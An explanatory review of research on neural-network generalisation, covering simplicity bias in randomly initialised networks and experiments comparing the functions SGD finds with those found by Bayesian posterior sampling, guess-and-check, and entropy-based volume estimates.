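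They used these methods to estimate $P(S)$, the probability that a random network fits the whole training set, for sets of 10,000 images. When they randomised a growing share of the labels, $P(S)$ fell by many orders of magnitude. A result from learning theory, the PAC-Bayes theorem, connects this number to generalisation. If we sample a network from the posterior for $m$ training examples, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of those examples, its expected error $\epsilon$ on new inputs satisfies

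$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \;\le\; \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

The more probable the training labels are under the prior, the lower the guaranteed maximum error. For a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, this maximum was 13.4% on MNIST and 48.5% on CIFAR-10. The trained networks had errors of 2.3% and 32.0%. Guessing between two classes gives an error of 50%, so the guarantee for CIFAR-10 is barely better than chance, although the guarantees rank the two datasets correctly. The theorem covers networks sampled from the posterior, so applying it to networks trained with SGD assumes that SGD picks functions with similar probabilities.

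A Gaussian process assigns probabilities only to outputs, so even an exact value of $P(f)$ doesn't determine which algorithm is most common among the networks that compute $f$.

### Changing the activation function

The bias depends on the network's components. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, compared random networks with different activation functions, the nonlinear functions that units apply to their weighted sums. They evaluated each network on a grid of two-number inputs, which turns the function it computes into a grey-scale image. They measured the function's complexity by the average frequency of the waves that make up the image. Measures based on polynomials and compression gave closely matching results.

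Virtually all the random ReLU networks computed low-complexity functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Larger weights stretch a ReLU network's function without adding finer detail, because doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. Tanh is nearly a straight line for small inputs, but large weights make it act like a step, and several layers of steps can divide the grid into many small regions. Sine and Gaussian activations also gave more complex functions as depth and weight size increased.

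Teney and colleagues found that residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, kept complexity low for every activation function. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations in a layer to a standard mean and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Making layers wider had no effect on complexity. They also built a network with no preference among frequencies. With random parameters, it computed functions that looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was useless in practice.

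Most of these networks were small, but Teney and colleagues also sampled text from GPT-2 with untrained, random parameters. The model produced fairly repetitive sequences. Replacing its usual activation function with tanh or sine made the sequences more complex, and replacing it with ReLU made them simpler. Only some network designs therefore have a simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues suggest that these designs became popular partly because their bias suits real data.

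### The chaotic regime

These comparisons don't establish whether simplicity bias makes networks generalise, because the architectures also differ in other ways. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) changed the bias while keeping the architecture fixed. It used a tanh network with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units, and varied $\sigma_w$, the standard deviation that sets the size of the random weights. When the weights are small, similar inputs become more alike as they pass through the layers. Above a certain size, the network enters the chaotic regime, where similar inputs move further apart and a tiny change to the input can produce an unrelated output. The paper mainly compared $\sigma_w = 1$ with $\sigma_w = 8$, which is well inside the chaotic regime.

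They used Bayes' rule to separate the effect of the network from the effect of the data. By this rule, the posterior is proportional to $P(S\mid f)\,P(f)$. The prior $P(f)$ depends on the architecture and the parameter distribution but not on the data. The likelihood $P(S\mid f)$ depends on the data but not on the network. It is 1 if $f$ fits every training label and 0 otherwise. Averaged over training sets of $m$ examples, it becomes

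$$(1-\epsilon(f))^m,$$

where $\epsilon(f)$ is the share of all inputs that $f$ labels wrongly. By this formula, a function that is wrong on a tenth of the inputs has about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. More data thus removes inaccurate functions quickly, but it does nothing to choose between functions that fit.

The number of functions roughly doubles with each unit of complexity, so there are about a thousand times as many functions of complexity 60 as of complexity 50. At $\sigma_w = 1$, each function of complexity 60 is also about a thousand times less likely than each function of complexity 50, so the two groups have similar total probability. The prior probability of drawing any function of a given complexity was in fact nearly the same across complexities.

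At $\sigma_w = 8$, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset how quickly the number of functions grows with complexity. Even a prior that fell as $2^{-0.9K}$, only slightly more slowly than $2^{-K}$, would make functions of complexity 120 together about a thousand times more probable than those of complexity 20.

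Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 patterns and tested them on the rest. The chaotic network made many more errors than the other network when the target function was simple, and it usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both networks did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training set did no better than chance on any target.

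Raising $\sigma_w$ also changes where training starts, so the poorer results could come from gradient descent working poorly with large weights. To check how much the prior explained, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by an estimate of the likelihood at that level. The product captured the main features of the complexity of the functions SGD learned, for both values of $\sigma_w$. Teney and colleagues also found evidence that the starting point isn't the main cause. When they started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased towards simplicity, training didn't lead to complex solutions.

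Larger weights and more layers also made tanh networks generalise worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The evidence there is weaker because Mingard and colleagues could not calculate the likelihood for systems this large, so they relied on the similarity of these systems to the small one.

### Simple in the same sense as the target

The prior is the same for every task, so it can't help on all of them. If a learner correctly predicts an unseen label for one target function, it will make the same prediction for a target that differs only in that label, and will be wrong. Averaged over all possible targets, a simplicity-biased learner does no better on unseen inputs than one that guesses.

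Whether a target counts as simple also depends on how simplicity is measured. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add several whole numbers from 0 to 15, take the remainder after dividing by $M$, and report whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. They set $M$ to 10, 7 and 4. The three versions are equally simple as programs, since they differ in only one number. But when $M$ is smaller, the label switches more often as the sum increases, so the function has higher frequencies. ReLU networks could fit the training data perfectly in all three versions, but they generalised only for $M = 10$. Some networks with other activation functions learned all three once Teney and colleagues multiplied the input to each activation by a suitable constant, which had to be larger for smaller $M$. Others failed with every constant, so the right level of complexity was not enough.

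In another experiment, Teney and colleagues trained networks on images that each showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour. Both the digit and the strength of the colour predicted the right answer in the training data, so the training labels alone could not determine which rule a network learned. Networks biased towards low complexity relied on the colour. Shifting the bias towards higher complexity made the networks better at using the digit up to a point, and then worse.

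## Does gradient descent find the functions that random sampling finds?

Random networks often favour simple functions, but gradient descent could still steer training towards functions that random draws rarely produce. Mingard and colleagues tested for this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, February 2021) by comparing how often SGD ended at a function with that function's posterior probability. A Bayesian sampler returns each function with exactly its posterior probability, and they concluded that SGD almost does the same.

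This is a test of search independence, although the parameter distribution was only nearly the same for the two methods.

### Two probabilities for each function

For any function $f$ that fits the training set $S$, the posterior $P_B(f\mid S)$ is the prior $P(f)$ divided by $P(S)$, which is the same for every function. So if one fitting function has a thousand times the posterior probability of another, it also has a thousand times the prior probability.

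The optimiser probability has a longer definition because it involves two sets of parameters, the starting values $\theta_0$ and the final values $\theta_1$:

$$P_{OPT}(f\mid S) = \iint \mathbb{1}[f_{\theta_1} = f]\; p_{OPT}(\theta_1\mid \theta_0, S)\; \tilde p(\theta_0)\; d\theta_0\, d\theta_1 .$$

From right to left, the terms correspond to drawing a starting point from $\tilde p$, running the optimiser on $S$, and checking whether the final network computes $f$. The middle term is a probability because the optimiser picks its batches at random, so the same starting point can lead to different final networks. The integral adds up all the ways of ending at $f$.

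Mingard and colleagues stopped training after the first epoch (one pass through the training set) in which the network made no training errors. They discarded runs that didn't reach this point within a set number of steps. In some experiments, they continued for 64 more error-free epochs, which they call overtraining.

### Estimating the optimiser probability

Estimating a function's probability by counting requires the same function to turn up many times. Two trained networks almost never agree on every possible image, so Mingard and colleagues recorded only the labels each network gave to a fixed test set, usually of 100 images. They also reduced each task to two classes. With 100 images, a function is then a string of 100 binary digits, and there are $2^{100}$ such strings, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. All of them are compatible with the training set, because it doesn't include the test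 images.

In the main experiment, the network classified MNIST digits as even or odd. It had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs, with almost two million parameters in total, and trained on 10,000 images. The researchers trained it a million times for the main result and between 10,000 and a million times for most others, each time from a new random start, and counted how often each string appeared.

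### Estimating the posterior without drawing networks

Drawing random parameters until a network fit the training data would have been infeasible. The 13.4% error bound that Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated for a convolutional network on MNIST corresponds to roughly one draw in $10^{600}$ fitting 10,000 labels. Mingard and colleagues therefore used the Gaussian-process approximation instead of sampling finite networks in their main experiments.

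How they did this depended on the loss. With mean squared error, training pushes the network's output towards a target of 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Write $\Sigma_{SS}$ for the covariances among the outputs for the training images, $\Sigma_{EE}$ for those among the test images, and $\Sigma_{ES}$ and $\Sigma_{SE}$ for those between the two sets. If the training outputs are close to their targets $y$, the test outputs follow a bell curve with

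$$\text{mean } \Sigma_{ES}(\Sigma_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \text{covariance } \Sigma_{EE}-\Sigma_{ES}(\Sigma_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\Sigma_{SE}.$$

The constant $\sigma^2$ sets how much the training outputs can differ from their targets, and they chose a small value, 0.002. They then sampled the outputs for the 100 test images, turned positive outputs into 1 and the rest into 0, and counted the resulting strings as they had for trained networks.

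This differs slightly from what guess and check would sample. Suppose there is one training image and one test image, and their outputs each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Guess and check accepts any network whose training output has the right sign, and 86% of those networks give the test image the same label. If the training output must be close to 1, 98% do. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats training and test labels differently but believe the effect is small.

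Cross-entropy, the more common loss for classification, penalises a network for giving the right label a low probability. It trains faster, but the matching posterior has no exact formula. These experiments therefore used expectation propagation, a standard method that approximates a difficult distribution with a bell curve. The posterior was estimated by computing approximate values of $P(f)$ and $P(S)$ separately and dividing $P(f)$ by $P(S)$.

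Expectation propagation tends to give probabilities that are too low, so all the estimates for a given task were multiplied by a constant. The constant was 3.59 for the main network on MNIST, but 97 for one of the other tasks and 115,000 for another. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change the functions' relative probabilities, so these experiments can test whether SGD and the posterior rank functions similarly, but they are much weaker evidence that the probabilities match in absolute size. The experiments also calculate a posterior only for functions that the optimiser found, so a function that random sampling favours but the optimiser never reaches would not appear on the plot.

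Mingard and colleagues ran actual guess and check on one small system, the network with seven binary inputs that Valle Pérez and colleagues had studied. They drew its parameters ten billion times and kept the draws that fitted 32 of the 128 patterns. The resulting probabilities were of the same order of magnitude as SGD's. With cross-entropy, SGD found the most likely function about twice as often as guess and check did. The squared-error Gaussian process also agreed reasonably well with the actual draws, but expectation propagation gave values that were far too low for more complex target functions. To get enough accepted draws, they had to choose targets that random networks often compute.

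### A few dozen labellings out of $10^{30}$

The main comparison used squared error, with a million SGD runs and a million samples from the Gaussian process. For both methods, the same few tens of the $10^{30}$ labellings accounted for 90% of the probability. The two methods' probabilities for each of these labellings typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is close given that the average labelling has a probability of $10^{-30}$.

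SGD and random sampling both found 913 of the same functions, which accounted for 99.96% of the posterior probability and 97.70% of the SGD probability. About one SGD run in 43 therefore ended at a function that never appeared among the million posterior samples, while random sampling almost never produced a function that SGD had missed. On average, SGD mislabelled 1.88% of the test images and random sampling mislabelled 1.61%.

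Such low error rates require a strong bias, because inaccurate labellings vastly outnumber accurate ones. Of the $10^{30}$ labellings, only 166,751 make three errors or fewer, and over half make between 47 and 53. There are 3.5 billion times as many labellings with ten errors as with two, so two errors can be a more likely result than ten only if the average two-error labelling is more than 3.5 billion times as probable as the average ten-error labelling.

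Mingard and colleagues checked this by randomly flipping some of the correct labels and estimating the posterior probability of the resulting labelling. On average, the log probability fell almost linearly as the number of errors rose, which they call an exponential bias towards low error. The estimates were rough, since by their own method the probabilities of all labellings added up to about 0.1 instead of 1. They could not measure the SGD probability of inaccurate labellings, which never turn up in a million runs, so they only conjecture that it falls in the same way.

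Functions with high posterior probability were also simpler, in the sense that fewer test images lay close to a boundary where the label changes. We would expect this if the simplicity bias of random networks carries over to the posterior.

### Which images are hard

Another of their findings makes the agreement on 913 functions less surprising than 913 separate coincidences would be. Some test images were much harder than others, and a network's mistakes on different images were nearly independent. The probability of a whole labelling was therefore close to a product of 100 numbers, one for each image.

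For example, suppose a test set has only two hard images, and networks get the first wrong 60% of the time and the second 30% of the time.

| Errors | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| only the first image | 0.6 × 0.7 | 42% |
| none | 0.4 × 0.7 | 28% |
| both images | 0.6 × 0.3 | 18% |
| only the second image | 0.4 × 0.3 | 12% |

The most common labelling contains a mistake, because most networks get the first image wrong. The most probable function on MNIST also made one error.

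If two methods agree on how hard each image is, they will also agree on the probability of every combination of mistakes. Mingard and colleagues found that SGD and random sampling agreed closely on the hardest images, and they think this helps explain the rest of the match. The result is then roughly that both methods misclassify the same images at the same rates. Equal accuracy alone would not guarantee this, but it is a simpler fact than a match between two probability distributions over $10^{30}$ functions, and a sloppily written digit might be hard for almost any learner.

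### Other data and other networks

They repeated the comparison on three more datasets. Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothing, which they split into two groups, one with shirts, coats and bags and the other with trousers, dresses and shoes. IMDb contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They classified these with an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time and carries information forward. The ionosphere dataset describes each radar signal with 34 numbers.

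SGD and random sampling agreed most closely on Fashion-MNIST. A convolutional network with max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch of the image, gave the same labelling of the 100 images more than 99% of the time with either method. Both methods had an average error of 2.0%, so they must have shared two mistakes as well as 98 correct labels. Mingard and colleagues trained the network only 2,000 times here, but that is plenty to show that one labelling dominates.

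Changing the architecture also affected both probabilities. In the experiments with cross-entropy, adding max-pooling made the most accurate labelling found, which has one error, more probable under both the posterior and the optimiser. Average error fell from 2.25% to 1.96%.

The match was looser on the reviews and the radar signals. The table gives the results with squared error, where both probabilities could be estimated by sampling.

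| Data and optimiser | Posterior probability on shared functions | Optimiser probability on shared functions | Mean error, random sampling | Mean error, optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SGD | 99.96% | 97.70% | 1.61% | 1.88% |
| IMDb, Adadelta | 54.1% | 77.0% | 5.04% | 5.22% |
| Ionosphere, Adam | 43.1% | 99.8% | 5.41% | 4.59% |

(Adadelta and Adam are variants of SGD that adjust the step size separately for each parameter.)

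The poor figures in the IMDb row come from only 2,200 trained networks and 26,000 posterior samples. With so few networks, a function with a probability of one in ten thousand would usually be missing from the trained networks even if SGD and the posterior agreed perfectly. On the ionosphere data, Adam almost always found a function that random sampling also found, but more than half of the posterior probability lay on functions that Adam never found. Adam was apparently more selective than the posterior, and also more accurate.

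All of these tasks were fairly easy for the networks, partly by design. Mingard and colleagues used shorter test sets of 50 examples for the reviews and radar signals, and removed the most common words from the reviews, so that individual functions would recur often enough to count. When networks make frequent errors, they produce so many different labellings of the test set that hardly any repeat.

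### How much the optimiser changes

The posterior doesn't depend on the optimiser or its settings, so if we train the same network in two ways and get different functions, at least one of the two departs from the posterior. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network with four variants of SGD, using cross-entropy and batches of 128 images.

| Optimiser | Mean error, stopping at the first perfect fit | Mean error after 64 more epochs |
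|---|---|---|
| RMSprop | 1.02% | 1.01% |
| Adadelta | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| Adam | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adagrad | 2.63% | 2.19% |

All four optimisers gave function probabilities that correlated well with the posterior. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar probabilities, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other.

Batch size mattered about as much as the choice of optimiser. With Adam, the error was 1.13% for batches of 32 images, 2.20% for 128 and 2.67% for 512. Quadrupling the learning rate (the size of each step) for batches of 512 reduced the error to 2.14%, close to the result for 128, and gave the most common functions nearly the same probabilities as batches of 128 did. Adam with batches of 32 gave almost the same distribution as RMSprop with batches of 128. With squared error, by contrast, larger batches generalised better.

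These differences are small compared with the 50% error of random guessing, which is the relevant comparison for explaining why networks generalise at all. But they matter when choosing an optimiser, because Adagrad makes more than twice as many mistakes as RMSprop, and the posterior can't explain that gap. Mingard and colleagues caution that the ranking might change with other test sets or better-tuned settings.

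With cross-entropy loss, longer training brought the optimisers closer to the posterior. The probability of the most accurate function rose slightly, and the probabilities scattered less around the posterior prediction. The opposite happened with the single unit trained on two labels, where long training drove the probability of "copy *b*" to 1 while its posterior probability stayed at 0.38.

They also compared both methods with the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks and infinitely small steps. Although the kernel is a model of gradient descent, it matched the functions SGD found less well than random sampling did. The functions it produced accounted for only 65.8% of the SGD probability, compared with 97.70% for the functions from random sampling. Its average error was closer to SGD's, at 1.69% compared with 1.88% for SGD and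 1.61% for random sampling.

The kernel put much of its probability on one function with two errors and missed many functions that SGD and random sampling both found, even though it was sampled ten times as often as SGD. Mingard and colleagues suspected that the infinitely small steps were the cause but had not established this. The comparison shows why they looked at individual functions, since the wrong method would have seemed the better match on average error alone.

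### More training data

With more training data, the two probabilities matched more closely. Mingard and colleagues trained the MNIST network on sets of different sizes, using Adam and cross-entropy. The error fell from 6.65% with 1,000 images to 3.33% with 5,000, 2.20% with 10,000 and 0.89% with 20,000. The most common functions also became several orders of magnitude more probable, and fewer functions accounted for 90% of the runs.

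With 1,000 training images, squared error and Adagrad, only about 40% of training runs ended in a function that random sampling also found. With 5,000 or more images, nearly all of them did.

Some of the tighter match is unavoidable, because two learners that each misclassify one image in 100 can disagree on at most two of those images, whatever the reason for their accuracy. Any two successful methods will therefore look more alike as the data improve. Sampling also works better when the probability is spread over fewer functions. The tighter match is consistent with a link between SGD and volume, but it is weaker evidence for one than it first appears.

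### Randomising a fifth of the labels

The agreement broke down when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the MNIST training labels. The network still had to fit all 10,000 training labels, including the wrong ones. They again used squared error and recorded the network's answers on 50 correctly labelled test images.

| Training labels | Mean error, random sampling | Mean error, SGD |
|---|---|---|
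| all correct | 3.22% | 2.64% |
| 20% randomised | 5.80% | 13.4% |

(The errors in the first row are higher than in the main experiment because this small test set happened to include a hard image.)

With randomised labels, the functions that both methods found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the SGD probability. SGD still found nearly all the functions that random sampling produced most often, but about three in four SGD runs ended at a function that random sampling never produced. These functions were much less accurate.

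Too few samples would not explain why SGD's average error is more than twice as high. If both methods had the same distribution over functions, a small sample might miss rare functions in both cases, but it would not produce a gap this large. For this task, then, the result depends on the search method, because the two runs used the same architecture and training set and differed only in that, apart from any error in the Gaussian-process approximation.

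Mingard and colleagues attribute the breakdown to a weaker bias in the posterior. When they randomised labels, the average probability of a labelling fell less steeply as its errors increased. With 20% or 50% of labels randomised, it no longer fell fast enough to offset the much larger number of inaccurate labellings. They conclude that a huge number of such labellings should dominate both probabilities. That fits SGD better than random sampling, which still averaged fewer than three errors in 50. The two results come from different losses and approximations, which may explain the mismatch. The weaker bias plausibly explains why the two methods gave different results, but it doesn't explain why SGD did so much worse.

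### Why volume might predict where training ends

It is odd that gradient descent, which follows a slope from one point to the next, should end at functions in proportion to how often random draws produce them. Mingard and colleagues don't expect this of learners in general. Their explanation, which they call heuristic, compares two sizes for each function:

- its volume, meaning the share of parameter space where the network computes it, which gives $P_B$
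- its basin of attraction, meaning roughly the set of starting points from which the optimiser is likely to end at it, which gives $P_{OPT}$

Gradient descent and random sampling can favor different functions, since a small region of solutions might lie at the bottom of a wide valley. Suppose one function has $10^{10}$ times the volume of another, but the shape of the loss landscape gives the smaller one a hundredfold advantage. Training is still $10^8$ times as likely to end at the larger one. If the larger one had only three times the volume, the same advantage would make training about 33 times as likely to end at the smaller one.

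So the argument needs volumes that differ by many orders of magnitude. Random networks with a strong simplicity bias have such volumes, and the posterior for MNIST varies over hundreds of orders of magnitude in some of their experiments. If the bias is weak, the peculiarities of the optimiser can outweigh it, and they think this happened with the randomised labels. They expected the agreement to weaken for networks in the chaotic regime for the same reason, but had not yet tested this.

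The argument is strong for comparisons between accurate and inaccurate functions, but weaker for comparisons within the small group of functions that SGD actually finds. Their probabilities are much closer together, so an optimiser's biases could easily reorder them. Mingard and colleagues call it striking that the probabilities under SGD and random sampling still correlate so well within this group. This is probably partly because mistakes on different images are nearly independent, but that doesn't explain why SGD and random sampling agree on which images are hard.

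An argument from physics leads to the same conclusion. Gradient descent with a little random noise behaves like a particle that moves downhill while being jostled from all sides. In the long run, the particle visits each region with a probability that depends on the region's volume and height, and we can interpret this distribution as a Bayesian posterior. But the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others, so SGD's long-run distribution isn't exactly the posterior. Reaching any long-run distribution could also take too long to happen in practice.

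Mingard and colleagues prefer an analogy with evolution, because it doesn't require a long run. Schaper and Louis (2014) described an effect they called the arrival of the frequent. An RNA molecule's genetic sequence affects the shape it folds into, and some shapes have vastly more sequences than others. A population that changes by random mutation will usually find a common shape long before a rare one, so a rare shape that would work just as well or better may never get the chance to compete. The RNA shapes found in nature roughly follow the frequencies that come from picking sequences at random, even though a long and complicated search produced them.

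Training that stops at the first perfect fit resembles this, because we keep whichever solution comes first. The analogy also depends on very unequal frequencies. If every shape had a similar number of sequences, the order of arrival would depend on the particular starting point and mutations. Gradient descent differs importantly from mutation because it uses information about which direction reduces the loss. Mingard and colleagues call the analogy intriguing and say it needs further work.

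### What they concluded

Mingard and colleagues conclude that the posterior is the "first order determinant" of where SGD ends, and that smaller differences depend on the optimiser and its settings. They separate two questions that people often treat as one. The first is why overparameterised networks generalise at all, when most functions that fit the data don't. They think the answer must lie in the parameter-function map, because a network sampled at random from those that fit the data would generalise nearly as well. The second is how to improve a network that already generalises, and the optimiser matters for that.

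They also caution that most of their tasks were image classification with low error rates, and that the optimiser might matter more where errors are common. They acknowledge that they mainly used one training set and one test set for each task. A second set of 100 MNIST images gave similar results, but they did not average over many training sets.

Their conclusion is about which functions networks learn. They did not look inside any network, so two runs that gave the same 100 labels could have produced them by different algorithms.

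### The early debate

One of the people involved in the work introduced it to AI safety researchers in a 2020 forum post, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. The post argues that if someone builds very capable AI systems from neural networks, we will need to know which functions training favours in order to predict how those systems behave in new situations.

A later review on the same page as *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* extends the result to overparameterised systems in general. It proposes that a single draw from the starting distribution, conditioned on the parameters being optimal, is a good approximation of training. The reviewer called it the most important work on understanding neural networks at the time. But the experiments covered a few kinds of network on small tasks, and the approximation already fails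 for the randomised labels.

The same reviewer was more doubtful at first, objecting that many of the plots showed large departures from equality and that there was no statistical measure of fit. The reviewer concluded that the data established a bias from the architecture but did not rule out a sizeable one from SGD. A rough calculation changed the reviewer's mind. SGD mostly found functions with a posterior above about $10^{-10}$, and such functions typically had error rates of about 5%, about the same as SGD's. This leaves little for SGD to add, at least to the nearest few per cent, though the calculation is too rough to detect the difference between Adagrad and RMSprop.

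Other readers objected that the experiments compared SGD with a Gaussian process rather than with randomly sampled finite networks. One argued that a Gaussian process usually predicts less well than a trained network, so a resemblance between them can't explain why the network does well. In these experiments the Gaussian process did about as well as SGD, and slightly better on MNIST, so the objection is weak for the tasks that Mingard and colleagues chose, but it is stronger for harder tasks. They themselves cite Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who approximated the posterior of finite networks by another method and found larger differences from SGD.

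Another reader argued from the results of Wenzel and colleagues that SGD doesn't work because it is Bayesian, since making it more Bayesian doesn't help. The post's author replied that SGD could roughly follow the posterior and also have a small extra bias towards simple functions, in which case it would generalise better than exact sampling. That reply is consistent with the data, but it implies that the optimiser contributes something beyond approximating the posterior.

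Some of the discussion was about where in parameter space the two methods end up. SGD that stops at the first perfect fit reaches only the edge of the region that fits, while random sampling can land anywhere inside it. One answer was that in a space with millions of dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its edge. For a ball in a million dimensions, the outermost 0.001% of the radius contains about 99.995% of the volume. The regions that fit aren't balls, but a similar effect would explain why 64 more epochs made little difference. The starting distribution also matters, and the post's author agreed that a network whose weights all start at exactly zero would not behave like a random sample.

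Perhaps the most cautious view came from a researcher whose own experiments had suggested that gradient descent and random search should differ. He accepted that random search is a good first-order approximation, but remained unsure how much the second-order errors matter and suspected that they might grow with more gradient descent. The results after 64 extra epochs on MNIST suggest otherwise, but that is little extra training on an easy task.

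## Does the agreement hold when finite networks are sampled directly?

The 2021 comparisons with 10,000 training images compared SGD with a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks. Sampling finite networks at random avoids that approximation, but it works only for tiny training sets. If a random network's yes-or-no labels were like independent coin tosses, one draw in 65,536 would fit 16 images and one in 4.3 billion would fit 32. With ten classes, fitting 32 images would take about $10^{32}$ draws. Researchers have therefore either used very few images or estimated volumes in parameter space by methods that don't need a random draw to fit the data.

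Most of this work compares average test accuracy, whereas Mingard and colleagues counted individual labellings. A difference in average accuracy shows that two methods find different functions, but methods with the same average accuracy may still find different functions.

### Guess and check on a few images

Chiang, Ni and colleagues tested whether networks generalise when their parameters are found without gradients (*Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, 2022). They drew every parameter of LeNet, a small convolutional network, uniformly between −1 and 1, and kept the draws that fitted a training set of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. LeNet has more than 10,000 parameters, and they note in the slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, that it can fit all the training images and still get 10,000 test images wrong.

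The randomly drawn networks still generalised well, much better than linear models and about as well as SGD-trained networks with similar training loss. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that among networks that fit the training data, those that generalise well occupy far more of parameter space than those that don't. If so, almost any search would find a network that generalises well, and SGD's particular biases would be secondary.

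Chiang and colleagues also tested two other gradient-free methods, using larger training sets with more classes. Pattern search changes one parameter at a time, and random greedy search samples near the best solution so far. The networks found by both methods generalised about as well as those trained with SGD, but Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods improve a network step by step, so the solution they reach depends on the path taken as well as on volume.

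SGD matches guess and check only among networks with similar loss. A network that gets every training label right has a lower loss when its margins are wider. SGD keeps lowering the loss after it has eliminated all training errors, while most networks found by guess and check have a fairly high loss. Chiang and colleagues therefore sorted the networks into bins by loss and compared accuracy within each bin. Without the bins, SGD would do "much much better", according to their slides. But the posterior $P_B(f\mid S)$ includes every draw that fits the training labels, whatever its loss, so a typical draw from the posterior generalised worse than a typical SGD run in their experiments.

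### Starting weights that stall SGD

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) repeated the comparison and found that the original starting weights had lowered SGD's test accuracy. For each method, Peleg and Hein collected 2,000 LeNets that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the weights started between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With better starting weights, SGD reached 96.3% and guess and check stayed about the same.

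The reason lies in the loss. If the right label's score exceeds the wrong one's by $m$, the loss for that image is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$, and its slope with respect to $m$ has size

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The slope of the loss is 0.27 when $m = 1$ but about two billionths when $m = 20$. Large weights produce large scores, so once the labels are right, the slope almost vanishes and SGD barely changes the weights. The usual remedy is Kaiming initialisation, which draws smaller weights for units with more inputs. For a ReLU with 400 inputs, it gives the weights a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.58 for a uniform draw between −1 and 1.

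Guess and check doesn't depend on the scale of the weights. In these networks, doubling all the weights in a layer doubles both scores and leaves every label unchanged. The uniform initialisations that Peleg and Hein compared differ only in the scale of each layer, so they all give the same prior $P(f)$ and the same posterior. Yet SGD's accuracy differed by almost 13 points between them, so the posterior can't match SGD in both cases. It came close to SGD when the network was badly initialised.

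Two further experiments suggest that extra training explains only part of the gap. Peleg and Hein ran SGD for 60 epochs, while Mingard and colleagues mostly stopped at the first perfect fit. But after a single epoch from Kaiming weights, SGD's networks were already more accurate than random networks with the same loss, after allowing for the scale of the weights. Their losses were similar to those from guess and check. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fitted the training data perfectly. Test accuracy improved in almost every case, to about the level of ordinary SGD. This suggests that with 16 training images, SGD moves away from the typical fitting network even when it starts at one.

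### What width and depth change

Chiang and colleagues also reported that wider networks found by guess and check generalise better within a given loss bin. This result depends on how one corrects the loss for the scale of the weights. Some correction is needed because scaling up the weights of a network that fits the training data lowers its loss without changing any predicted label.

Chiang and colleagues divided a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms, each of which is the square root of the sum of the layer's squared weights. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the network's steepness, the fastest rate at which its output changes as the input changes. Dividing an image's output by the steepness gives a lower bound on the distance from that image to the nearest point where the label changes.

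The Frobenius norm of a wide layer can be much larger than its steepness. A layer that copies its inputs has a steepness of 1 at any width, but its Frobenius norm is 10 with 100 units and 100 with 10,000. A wide network can therefore get a worse normalised loss than a narrow one that computes the same function. As width increased, random networks in the same bin became more accurate with the Frobenius correction but less accurate with the steepness correction. Peleg and Hein could measure steepness only at the training and test images, so they based their main conclusions on average accuracy without bins.

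Peleg and Hein then varied width and depth in LeNet, a fully connected network and a small network with residual connections, using at most 32 training images. Greater width improved SGD's results in every case. Guess and check's results stayed about the same, apart from a slight gain for LeNet on CIFAR-10, and the share of random draws that fitted the training set didn't change. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD rather than to the architecture. Even their narrowest network generalised much better when trained on 400 images, so it has good parameter settings that SGD doesn't find from a few images.

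Extra layers consistently made guess and check worse and made SGD worse or left it unchanged. Since both methods followed a similar trend, Peleg and Hein attribute the effect of depth to the architecture. They expect both methods might benefit from depth with enough data, but they can't test this for guess and check.

Randomly sampled deeper networks were also less likely to fit the training set, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign that depth produces more complex functions. But depth could instead be producing simpler ones. In infinitely wide ReLU networks, added depth favours functions that give most inputs the same label, and these rarely fit a training set that contains both labels.

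### Treating parameters as particles

Physicists can measure volumes without needing random draws that fit the training data. They treat a network's parameters as the positions of particles and its loss as their energy, then simulate how the particles move. The logarithm of the volume at a given loss corresponds to entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), an early study of small networks, found that states of roughly maximum entropy were much more accurate on test data than those reached by typical training.

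Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, extended this to four tasks, including MNIST. Their simulation uses the gradient to explore faster, but it still estimates a volume for each combination of training loss and test performance. At low training loss, the most common kind of network generally matched or outperformed the networks that SGD found. They call this the high-entropy advantage. The version published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026 notes that the advantage was larger in narrow networks. In one example, it faded at a width of 1,000 units.

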